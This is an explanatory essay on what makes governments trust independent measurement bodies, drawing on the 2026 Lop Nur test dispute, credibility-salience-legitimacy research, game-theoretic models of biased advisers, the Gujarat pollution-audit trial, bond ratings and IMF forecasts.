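# Independent measurement bodies in international governance: what makes governments trust and use their findings, and what this means for evaluating AI systems

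## What is an independent measurement body, and what counts as uptake?

An independent measurement body is an organisation that produces findings about a state, a firm or a technical system without being controlled by the party it measures or by any single user of the findings. Governments turn to such bodies when they do not trust one another's word on matters such as how much nuclear material a country holds, what a suspicious chemical sample contains, how much carbon dioxide an economy emits and, recently, what AI systems can do. Scholars of science policy, working mostly from environmental cases, have tried to explain why some of these findings change what governments do and many do not.

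A dispute from early 2026 illustrates the difficulty. On 6 February the United States accused China of carrying out an underground nuclear test on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. The same day, Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors from Vienna, said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time, and that closer analysis had not changed this. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes his statement. CSIS analysts also searched satellite images and found no sign of a test.

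Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, a US Assistant Secretary of State, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*). He said China had muffled it by "decoupling", which means setting off the device inside a large underground chamber to weaken the shockwaves that reach the surrounding rock. The station belongs to the CTBTO's own network. Floyd then issued a second statement (CTBTO, 2026), saying that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. He said that both were far below the level at which the network can identify nuclear explosions, about 500 tonnes of TNT, and that the data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence. China called the accusation entirely unfounded.

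Both governments therefore had the same data and a careful finding about them, but the finding did not settle their dispute. Yeaw relied on the network's measurements for his own case but rejected Floyd's cautious reading of them.

### Four kinds of body

The organisations that do this work differ a good deal in what they produce, and so in what a government can dispute.

Inspectorates send people to check sites in person. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material in its member states. Its findings typically compare what one named state declared with what the inspectors found. Inspectors need the state's cooperation to enter, and disputes about findings often start as disagreements over access.

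Sensor networks, such as the one in Vienna, record physical events continuously and measure every country with the same instruments. They don't record the cause of an event, so someone has to infer whether a tremor came from a mine, an earthquake or a bomb. Yeaw and Floyd disagreed about this inference.

Scientific assessment panels such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judge published research and report how well established its conclusions are, but make no measurements of their own. *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, by a committee of the US National Research Council, finds that assessments of how natural processes affect people have had much less success in winning acceptance than assessments of the processes themselves. Impact assessments are harder because they require knowledge of particular places and trades, and usually involve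 weighing one group's losses against another's gains.

Publishers of indicators and rankings combine many observations into a score and compare countries, as the World Bank did for business regulation in its *Doing Business* reports. Because these findings are comparative, a country can fall in the rankings without changing anything at home. The choice of weights may also affect the result as much as the data.

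Some bodies formally belong to more than one kind. The test-ban treaty provides further ways to verify disputed claims and smaller explosions, but nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force, as Floyd pointed out in remarks carried by Swissinfo's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China*. The states that must still ratify it before then include the United States, China and Russia.

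### Why governments delegate measurement

One reason is cost. The test-ban network has more than 300 stations around the world. Few governments could build such a network alone, and most would use it only now and then.

An independent body can also make access easier. A government can rarely put its own instruments on the territory of a rival or the rival's neighbours, but a host will more readily accept a station or an inspector under a treaty that puts everyone under the same obligation.

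The third reason is political, and probably the most important for disputed matters. Governments treat a figure from a rival's intelligence service as an accusation. To negotiate over emissions or warheads, they need a figure that each of them can use without appearing to concede the other's case. The National Academies committee, summarising theories of trust in policy, traces trust to shared values and to predictable behaviour in a setting that penalises deviations. Rival governments share few values, but a body with fixed procedures can offer some of that predictability.

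Governments that can afford their own monitoring seldom give it up when they delegate measurement to a shared body. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve American detection of low-yield nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment directly with the kind of test that Washington accuses China of conducting. The shared network left a gap in detecting blasts below 500 tonnes, and the United States is working to fill it for itself, so any resulting figure will again be American.

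### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Researchers most often describe the acceptance of findings in terms that come from a group at Harvard. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002) concluded that an audience's judgments of credibility, salience and legitimacy determine when scientific assessments change how governments act on environmental questions. A finding is credible to a user who believes it is technically sound and honestly reported. It is salient if it is relevant to a decision the user faces, at the time the user faces it. It is legitimate if the user believes the process behind it was fair to their interests and views.

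A companion paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, uses a thought experiment to show why all three are needed. When one scientist advises one official, the scientist may answer a question the official does not have, which is a failure of salience. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must also judge which of them is credible. Adding a second official with different interests raises questions of legitimacy, because each official will ask who framed the problem, whose concerns the experts considered and who chose the experts. An international measurement body always works in this last situation.

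Cash and colleagues argue that each attribute has a threshold, and that a finding that falls below any one of the three will probably fail however well it does on the others. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. The parties to the biodiversity convention were its intended audience, but they had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. For legitimacy, they point to the early IPCC, whose founders prioritized peer review and the vetting of participants. Developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were taking part.

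The evidence in the 2002 paper comes from a literature review, workshops with practitioners and comparative research in four areas: water management on the US Great Plains, forecasts of El Niño in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and North Atlantic fisheries. Cash and his co-authors repeated the central claim in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on eruption warnings. *Information and Influence* (Mitchell, Clark and Cash, 2006) makes the argument in a book whose cases include biosafety, persistent organic pollutants and rising seas in Maine and Hawai'i.

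The most persuasive evidence comes from comparisons between regions. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and a county extension agent brought farmers, state managers and federal hydrologists together over decades to build models of their shared aquifer. The farmers and managers chose the questions, the hydrologists kept their peer review, and the models informed regulation. Several Texan districts that drew on the same aquifer had no such go-between. By the late 1990s they wanted to limit pumping but lacked the information to convince their constituents. There is a similar contrast in El Niño forecasting. In the Pacific, a joint centre of US agencies and universities developed its forecasts with island water managers, using their local data. In southern Africa, the nearest equivalent was an American institute in New York, which struggled to get its forecasts used because it was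 foreign.

But the evidence comes from a small number of cases, and the same researchers judged both the attributes and the outcome. This risks circularity, because if governments ignored a report, an analyst can nearly always find some attribute that it lacked. Cash and colleagues claim only that thresholds exist, not that they know where they lie, and they admit that they found no formula for meeting all three. Findings about farmers who share an aquifer also may not apply to nuclear powers that suspect each other of cheating. The scheme has still been used elsewhere. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies a version of it to health advice. Cash returned to it in Cash and Belloy (2020), *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge*, which found tentative support for its usefulness in a "post-truth world". The scheme is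 best used as a checklist of ways to fail, since meeting its criteria does not guarantee success.

The three attributes can also conflict. When officials help set the questions, the answers are more relevant, but people may think politics has tainted the science. Excluding officials protects credibility but makes it more likely that the research will answer a question nobody asked. Sometimes a single step improves all three attributes, as when the Pacific forecasters incorporated local rainfall and streamflow records. Timing can also reduce the conflict. The US National Assessment of climate change began with regional groups that helped set its agenda, and left the expert analysis for later.

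Researchers disagree about which of these conflicts are real. Cash and colleagues hold that widening participation to gain legitimacy can reduce credibility. Jebeile (2024), in *From regional climate models to usable information*, argues that legitimacy can rise without reducing credibility, and that the unavoidable trade-off is between salience and credibility. Her example is the Swiss climate scenarios. Users there want projections for their own valley, so the modellers refine simulations from a 12 km grid to a 2 km grid and convert temperatures into measures such as heat stress. Each of these steps adds uncertainty. Much of the disagreement may come from how the two papers define credibility. Jebeile means the actual reliability of the information, whereas Cash and colleagues mean what an audience believes about it, and a fairer process can make a measurement look political without making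 it less accurate.

Because the attributes are judgments, one audience can accept a report that another rejects. In the aquifer disputes, state officials trusted the state geological survey for its expertise and peer review, while landowners thought its geologists did not understand local conditions. Few users can check a technical finding themselves, so they judge it by the process, the people involved and the organisation's record, and they more readily accept what others already accept. The National Academies committee adds that people often argue about values as though they were arguing about facts. A government that attacks a measurement may therefore have no real objection to the method, in which case better instruments will not change its position.

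### A ladder of uptake

Uptake is a government's use of a finding. We can divide it into four levels, from weakest to strongest: the government receives the finding, cites it, relies on it in a decision, and acts on it against its prior preference.

A finding can be misreported even at the stage of receipt. The Spanish news agency report that Swissinfo carried said the CTBTO had confirmed two "detonations", although Floyd had spoken only of seismic events.

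Citation is easy to observe but is weak evidence of uptake by itself. On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement to rebut the American charge (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), but China would surely have denied the charge without it. He also overstated the finding, because the network identifies explosions only from about 500 tonnes and cannot rule out a smaller one.

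A government relies on a finding when a different finding could have led it to a different decision. Yeaw warned that the United States might resume nuclear testing to avoid being at a disadvantage, basing the warning on the American reading of the seismic data, not on Floyd's. The highest level of uptake is even harder to reach. Examples would have been Washington withdrawing its accusation because of the CTBTO's statements, or Beijing opening Lop Nur to foreign inspectors because of the two tremors.

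Citation counts overstate influence because governments pick the findings that suit them, and may do so after they have made the decision. Suppose governments cite a body a hundred times in a year, and in ninety of those cases the finding agreed with what the government already wanted. At most ten of the citations can be on the top rung, and in some of those ten the government will have cited the finding only to dispute it. To separate the ten from the ninety, a researcher has to know what the government wanted before the finding arrived, which officials do not always put on record.

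The ladder underrates a body whose findings have slowly changed what governments want. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of how policy trials influence decision-makers, distinguishes concrete use, where a finding directly shapes a particular decision, from conceptual use, where ideas gradually change how a policy community thinks. Concrete use is hard to demonstrate because so many things affect any one decision, so the study measures changes in decision-makers' views instead.

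### Legal and practical independence

A body's legal independence depends on its founding documents, which establish who appoints and can dismiss its head, who sets its budget, and whether any outsider can change a finding before publication. Practical independence is visible in how the body acts, especially when a finding is unwelcome to someone who could retaliate. A body with strong legal protections may still soften its reports because it needs the measured party's permission for the next visit.

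A body can also act independently without firm legal standing. The CTBTO works under a treaty that is not in force, and its secretariat is still provisional. Yet Floyd declined to support an American accusation on the day it was made public, and eleven days later he confirmed two tremors, which did not help China. Each statement was awkward for a major power, which is decent evidence of practical independence. A body that has never displeased anyone provides no such evidence, even if its statute guarantees independence. The CTBTO evidence comes from only one episode, though, and neither power is known to have threatened the organisation during it.

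A measurement body can be independent and still answer to others. The go-betweens on the Great Plains answered to several parties, including voters, state agencies and a university, and Cash and colleagues credit this with making their work legitimate. The Pacific forecasters depended both on federal contracts and on island agencies that could withdraw if the forecasts were of no value to them. Control by a single user is the greater danger. The National Academies committee accepts that whoever commissions an assessment should help frame its questions, but warns that the assessment is less credible and legitimate once that party appears to control the process. The committee wants an explicit boundary between the commissioning party and the experts, especially during review. Where governments review the text, it would give the experts a veto over the scientific content.

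## Why would a government believe a measurement it did not make?

A government that cannot check a measurement can still ask whether the people who reported it would have reported something else if the facts had been different. If not, the report is not evidence of what the facts are. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this reasoning since the early 1980s, but most of these models concern advisers, experts and mediators, so they apply only partly to measurement bodies.

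### Cheap talk

"Cheap talk" is communication that carries no penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender knows the size of some quantity and a receiver does not. The sender makes a report, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. They want somewhat different decisions, and each knows what the other wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will never credibly report the exact value, only the range in which it lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two parties' preferences are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

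An invented example shows how a biased body can credibly report a range when it cannot credibly report an exact figure. Suppose a country's emissions could be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, with every value equally likely. The government will act on its best estimate, and the body measuring the emissions wants that estimate to be 10 units above the truth. If the government took exact figures at face value, the body would add 10 to each of them, so the government cannot take them at face value. But the body can credibly report whether emissions are below or above 30. If it reports "below", the government assumes 15, the middle of that range, and if it reports "above", the government assumes 65. When the true figure is 20, the body wants the government to assume 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports "below". The dividing line is 30 because, when the true figure is exactly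 30, the body wants the government to assume 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

A body that wanted to add 5 units could credibly report which of three ranges the figure fell in, while one that wanted to add 25 or more could convey no information. A government may therefore have good reason to believe a rough finding from a source even if it would dismiss that source's precise figures.

The model assumes that the sender can lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A measurement body whose samples other laboratories can re-examine is closer to the second case, though it may still choose which samples to report.

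### What an alarm is worth

Measurement bodies often report whether a country has broken a rule, which is simpler than reporting a quantity. In another example with invented figures, a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain country is violating a treaty. If there is a violation, the body's instruments detect it 90% of the time (the detection probability). If there is none, they still signal one 5% of the time (the false-alarm rate).

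In 2,000 such cases, we would expect 200 violations, of which the instruments detect 180 and miss 20. In the other 1,800 cases, they give 90 false alarms and 1,710 correct all-clears. An honest body reports all these results unchanged. It raises 270 alarms, of which 180 are real, so an alarm raises the chance of a violation from 10% to 180/270, or about 67%. The other third of the alarms are false, even though the body is honest, because violations are rare. Of its 1,730 all-clears, 20 are wrong, so an all-clear lowers the chance of a violation to about 1.2%.

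Now suppose the government thinks the body is hostile to the inspected country and that it invents an alarm in 30% of the cases where its instruments show nothing. That turns 519 of the 1,730 all-clears into alarms, including 6 where the instruments had missed a real violation. The body now raises 789 alarms, of which 186 are real, so an alarm increases the chance of a violation to only about 24%. But 14 of its 1,211 remaining all-clears are wrong, which is still 1.2%. A hostile body has no motive to clear a guilty country, so the government can trust its all-clears as much as an honest body's.

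A protective body instead makes its all-clears less reliable. If it suppresses 30% of its 270 alarms, 81 become all-clears, and 54 of those involved real violations. Of the 189 alarms it still raises, 126 are real, which is 67% as before. But 74 of its 1,811 all-clears, or about 4%, are now wrong.

| What the government believes about the body | Real violations among alarms | Chance of a violation after an alarm | Violations among all-clears | Chance of a violation after an all-clear |
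|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reports honestly | 180 of 270 | 67% | 20 of 1,730 | 1.2% |
| It invents alarms 30% of the time | 186 of 789 | 24% | 14 of 1,211 | 1.2% |
| It suppresses 30% of alarms | 126 of 189 | 67% | 74 of 1,811 | 4.1% |

Better instruments do little to reduce this kind of suspicion. Suppose the hostile body had perfect instruments, which caught all 200 violations and never gave a false alarm. It would still invent 540 alarms, so only 200 of its 740 alarms, or 27%, would be real. That is three percentage points more than with its old instruments. The same improvement would raise the figure for an honest body from 67% to 100%.

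Two governments can also read the same alarm differently without either making a mistake. If both would impose sanctions once the chance of a violation passed 50%, the government that considers the body honest will impose them, and the one that considers it hostile will not. Their initial estimates matter too. An ally of the accused country that first put the chance of a violation at 1% would raise it to only about 15% after an alarm from a body it fully trusted. Researchers have found that some voters even like a candidate better after hearing something bad about them. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes scenarios in which this response would be rational. Similarly, if officials believed that a rival government made accusations mainly when it had no evidence, a new accusation should lower their estimate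 of the chance of a violation.

### Findings that go against a known leaning

In the table, a biased body's report keeps its full weight only when the body would have preferred not to make it. An all-clear from a hostile body, or an alarm from a protective one, is as good as the same report from an honest body. Myers (1998) makes the same point about foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm a proposal would do in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

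Myers built on Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985). Calvert assumed only that a decision maker wants the best outcome and that advice is imperfect. He showed that in some reasonable circumstances, the decision maker should seek out advice that leans towards what they already favour, even if biased advice is no easier to get. Other theories had attributed this behaviour to the limits of human reasoning.

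A government that is reluctant to act might impose sanctions only if the chance of a violation exceeds 50%. In the figures above, the hostile body is useless to this government because neither of its reports puts the chance above 24%. The protective body's alarm raises it to 67%, so the government should prefer the body that shares its reluctance. An honest body would be better still, since it would report 180 real violations where the protective one reports 126. Bias is therefore no advantage in itself here, and the figures only help a government choose between two biased bodies.

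The dispute over Lop Nur is a small example. Officials in Beijing would probably expect CSIS, a Washington think tank, to lean towards the American case. By this reasoning, when CSIS found no signs of a test in its satellite images, Beijing had more reason to value that finding than a similar one from a Chinese institute. Washington had the same reason to take it seriously.

### Why a neutral reporter may not be believed

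*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) argues that a mediator who leans toward one side is often a better reporter than one with no leaning. In its model, two countries are close to war. One holds something the other wants and must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its rival would fight. A mediator has imperfect information about the rival's willingness to fight and can pass it on before the offer is made. The mediator can say anything without penalty, both countries know what it wants, and the three meet only once.

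A mediator that wants only to prevent war will call the rival determined whatever it has learned, because the first country will then concede more and war becomes less likely. Calling the rival weak would lead the first country to demand more, which makes war more likely. The first country will therefore ignore the mediator. In the working paper behind the article, Kydd (2002) derives how biased a mediator has to be to be believed. It must be somewhat biased towards the country it is talking to. Such a mediator wants that country to gain more, so it would willingly report that the rival was weak, and the country has reason to listen when it advises restraint. But a mediator that is too biased will urge large demands whatever it has learned, so its advice is of no use either.

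Kydd compares two cases. During the Falklands crisis of 1982, Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri did not believe it. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, the envoy of Russia, which favoured Serbia, persuaded Slobodan Milosevic to accept a deal over Kosovo, and Russian sources said they had told him to take a NATO ground attack seriously. The contrast fits the theory, but NATO had by then been bombing Serbia for months, whereas Britain had only sent a fleet. Kydd also cites a study by Christopher Gelpi of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers did worse when they were allied to the mediator. Gelpi's own explanation was that allies restrain each other, which would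 produce the same pattern even if the mediator conveyed no information.

A measurement body can face the same problem as a mediator who wants peace. If an inspectorate's leaders believe that a finding of cheating would start a war, they have a motive to suppress it, even if they favour neither side. Governments that recognise this motive will discount the inspectorate's reports that no one is cheating. Impartiality between the parties is therefore not enough, because governments also consider whether the body cares about the consequences of its report.

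Kydd's argument allows two exceptions. Someone who is indifferent to the outcome can be believed, as when a stranger tells you the time. A laboratory that analyses coded samples without knowing where they came from is close to this. Kydd also accepts that neutral experts may be credible when neither side knows the facts, such as the likely effects of an agreement. Measuring how fast a shared aquifer is falling fits this second case. An accusation of secret nuclear testing does not, because the accused government knows whether it tested.

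But bias can stop a mediator from persuading two parties to trust each other, according to *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006). In a single round, a mediator who leans towards one side fails at this, as does one who cares only about cooperation. To succeed, the mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it, and not stand to lose too much from conflict.

### Members with opposed leanings

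If governments won't believe that anyone is neutral, a body might combine people whose leanings are known and opposed. To extend the invented example, suppose the body has two members who see the same instrument readings and report separately. One is hostile to the inspected country and invents alarms 30% of the time, and the other is protective of it and suppresses 30% of alarms.

In 189 of the 2,000 cases both members report an alarm, and 126 of these (67%) involve a violation. In 1,211 cases both report an all-clear, and 1.2% of these involve a violation. Both rates are the same as for an honest body. In the other 600 cases the hostile member reports an alarm and the protective one does not. Sixty of these (10%) involve a violation, which is the same rate as across all 2,000 cases, so the government learns nothing from the disagreement. The pair therefore gives a fully credible finding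 in 70% of cases.

This is worse than an honest body, which is informative every time, but it doesn't require governments to agree about whom to distrust. When the two members agree on an alarm, a government that suspects only the hostile member will reach 67% confidence in it, and so will one that suspects only the protective member. With two hostile members, an alarm from both would justify only about 43% confidence if they invented alarms independently. If they always invented them together, the second alarm would add no information.

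This arithmetic ignores the fact that real members would adjust their reports to each other. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) allows for this by modelling two perfectly informed experts who speak in turn to a decision maker. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Opposed experts still hold something back unless they can rebut each other in an extended debate, in which case the decision maker may learn everything they know. An earlier version of the paper adds that a cabinet of extremists is worthless, so opposed members are useful only if each would sometimes admit that the other was right.

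Differences of opinion may have another benefit. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models an adviser who works harder to gather evidence when they disagree with the decision maker, but discloses less of what they find. In this model, the decision maker still does best to choose someone who disagrees at least a little.

More recent work suggests caution about adding members. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may have to drop the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful. Giving every interested government a seat could create a similar problem if it led the best-informed members to withhold information.

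### Unknown leanings and reputation

The examples so far assume that the government knows which way the body leans. Often it does not, because the leaning may come from the staff, the mandate or whoever pays for the work. Suppose it thinks the body is equally likely to be the hostile or the protective one in the table. Pooling the two rows, the chance of a problem is 312/978, or 32%, after an alarm and 88/3,022, or 2.9%, after an all-clear. When the government knew the leaning, one of the two reports kept its full value, but now both lose some. Declaring members' interests could therefore help by revealing the leaning, even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

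The government may instead be unsure whether the body is honest. If it considers the honest body and the hostile one equally likely, an alarm has a 35% chance of being correct (366 of 1,059). The alarm also makes the government more suspicious of the body. Hostile bodies raise 789 of the 1,059 alarms, so the chance that this body is hostile rises from 50% to 75%. An honest body therefore loses trust as soon as it reports a violation, before anyone knows whether it was right. The chance that the body is hostile then falls to about 51% if later evidence confirms the violation, or rises to 87% if it shows there was none.

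A body can earn trust over many reports. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person with uncertain motives who becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. It also identifies situations in which that person gains by using the reputation to deceive. A dishonest reporter may be scrupulous about small matters for years to be believed once about a large one, so a good record on routine findings is weaker evidence when the stakes suddenly rise.

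Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, study a source that values its future credibility and whose audiences later get a rough indication of the truth. They find that concern for credibility can be as effective as a binding promise about how to report, but only when the best promise would be to report honestly. It is less effective when the source would gain by promising to shade the truth in some fixed way. Kydd (2006) concludes that a mediator's concern for its reputation for honesty can outweigh a limited bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democratic mediators have more to lose from deceiving because their press is more likely to expose them.

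Reputation can keep a measurement body honest only if the truth eventually comes out. Kydd points out that if a mediator's warning leads to concessions and there is no war, nobody learns whether the rival would have fought. Measurement bodies vary a great deal in how soon their findings can be checked. A later survey may confirm an estimate of a forest's area within a year or two, but the cause of the two tremors near Lop Nur in 2020 was still in dispute in 2026. Reputation should therefore protect honesty best in routine work that others can repeat. It should protect it least when a body makes a rare accusation, which is when governments most need that protection.

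### Pretended disbelief

A government may also deny a finding it believes. If it does not want to punish an ally, it can privately put the chance of a violation at 67% and still announce that the body is biased. It would say this whatever it believed, so public rejections of findings are poor evidence that a body lacks credibility. A government's actions are better evidence when they require it to give something up. If it dismisses an alarm in public but quietly moves its satellites to watch the site, it probably took the alarm seriously.

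Other governments may be able to deter this pretence, and Kydd's account of why countries accept mediators who are biased against them suggests how. In his model, a country that wants to hide its weakness would prefer to refuse a mediator. But if everyone treats refusal as a sign of weakness, refusing reveals what the country wants to hide, so even weak countries accept. If everyone treats refusal as a sign of strength, countries no longer all accept. By analogy, a state that turns inspectors away loses little if other governments think it is defending its sovereignty, and much more if they assume it is guilty.

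## Does it matter who pays and appoints the measurers?

The invented examples above took a body's leaning as given. Real leanings often come from whoever hires and pays the people who measure. Economists changed these arrangements at random for a group of factories in western India, most of them textile mills, and recorded what happened. This setting is very different from nuclear inspection, but it provides the strongest causal evidence on the question.

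### The Gujarat audit trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, samples the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The court that created the system added some protections. An audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team can take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm that files false reports can lose its licence.

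*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that these rules had not worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile mill cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same outlets soon after the auditors' visits. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, and the engineers found 59%.

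The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the existing audit system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that it could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit whatever the results, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small margin. The college engineers then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew about these backchecks but not when they would happen.

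In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how close their readings came to the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The trial's averages imply that at least a third of the auditors' all-clears were wrong under the old rules, since auditors passed about 85 of every 100 readings and the engineers passed about 56. Under the new rules, auditors passed about 67 and the engineers about 62, so the minimum share of wrong all-clears fell to roughly 8%. A government could believe the old auditors' alarms but not their all-clears, as with the protective body in the earlier table.

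Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The reforms therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the reform were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because they discharged cleaner water. But the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

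This pattern reflects how the regulator enforced the limits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A truthful audit therefore exposed the heaviest polluters to severe sanctions but made little difference to plants with much lower readings, so more accurate findings changed behaviour only where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

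### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If the auditor is paid a fixed fee but the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If the regulator assigns auditors at random but the fee doesn't cover the sampling, auditors will keep inventing numbers. If auditors are paid more but their work isn't backchecked, they can keep the extra money without doing more, and they have no reason to refuse a bribe. Backchecks are a weak deterrent if the plant can still decide whether to rehire the auditor.

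There are two hints about the effects of individual parts of the reform, but neither comes from the randomisation. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, provided that nothing else changed at that moment. When the engineers began to visit some plants outside the reform, auditors whose work had recently been checked in this way reported more accurately at other plants outside the reform, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

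The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues accept that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Bond ratings

The history of bond ratings gives a second and weaker test. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and either the investors who use the rating or the borrower who issues the bond can pay for it. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P's switch. While S&P still charged investors, it gave bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Once it charged issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only where S&P had a stronger motive to please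 the issuer, which the researchers judged by how large a fee S&P could expect and how weak the bond's credit quality was.

A general improvement in borrowers' finances is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout. But S&P chose when to switch, and may have had other reasons to change its ratings at that time. The comparison is good evidence that the source of the fee affected the ratings, but it does not show which ratings were right, since a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate.

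Investors may also want a particular answer. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters lean towards the position of the investors who pay them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors of its own, who could scrutinise the rating. Charging the users of a measurement instead of the party measured may therefore only change the direction of the bias, particularly if one user pays most of the fee.

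### The International Monetary Fund's forecasts

International bodies usually get their money from many member governments, which resembles Gujarat's central pool. But the members also govern the body, and some have much more influence than others. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty and publishes forecasts for nearly every economy. In the mid-2000s the United States held about 17% of its votes, which was enough to block major decisions alone because they needed 85%.

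*The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) tested whether this influence affected the forecasts by comparing what the IMF predicted each autumn for the following year with what then happened, in up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. IMF staff start with an econometric model, then adjust its results using their own judgement and what they learn from governments, and politics could influence these adjustments. The paper measured each country's closeness to the United States by how often the two voted the same way in the UN General Assembly.

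They found no general optimism in the IMF's forecasts. Inflation forecasts for rich countries were on average 0.24 percentage points too low, but growth forecasts for other countries were 0.36 points too pessimistic. However, as elections approached, countries that voted with the United States tended to receive inflation forecasts that were too low, and countries that voted against it received forecasts that were too high. Kenya, which seldom voted with the United States, held an election in 2002. The IMF forecast inflation of about 5% for that year, but the actual figure was 2%. The researchers estimate that Kenya's voting record and the election accounted for 2.7 points of this error. For Argentina in 2003, they attribute only 0.4 points of a 34.6-point error to the same causes, so politics was not the main reason for some of the largest errors.

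The results for growth are less stable. Countries close to the United States received more optimistic growth forecasts in the full sample, but the relationship reversed in one test that left out the riskiest borrowers. Other research had found that temporary members of the UN Security Council receive easier IMF loans, but they did not receive better forecasts of either kind.

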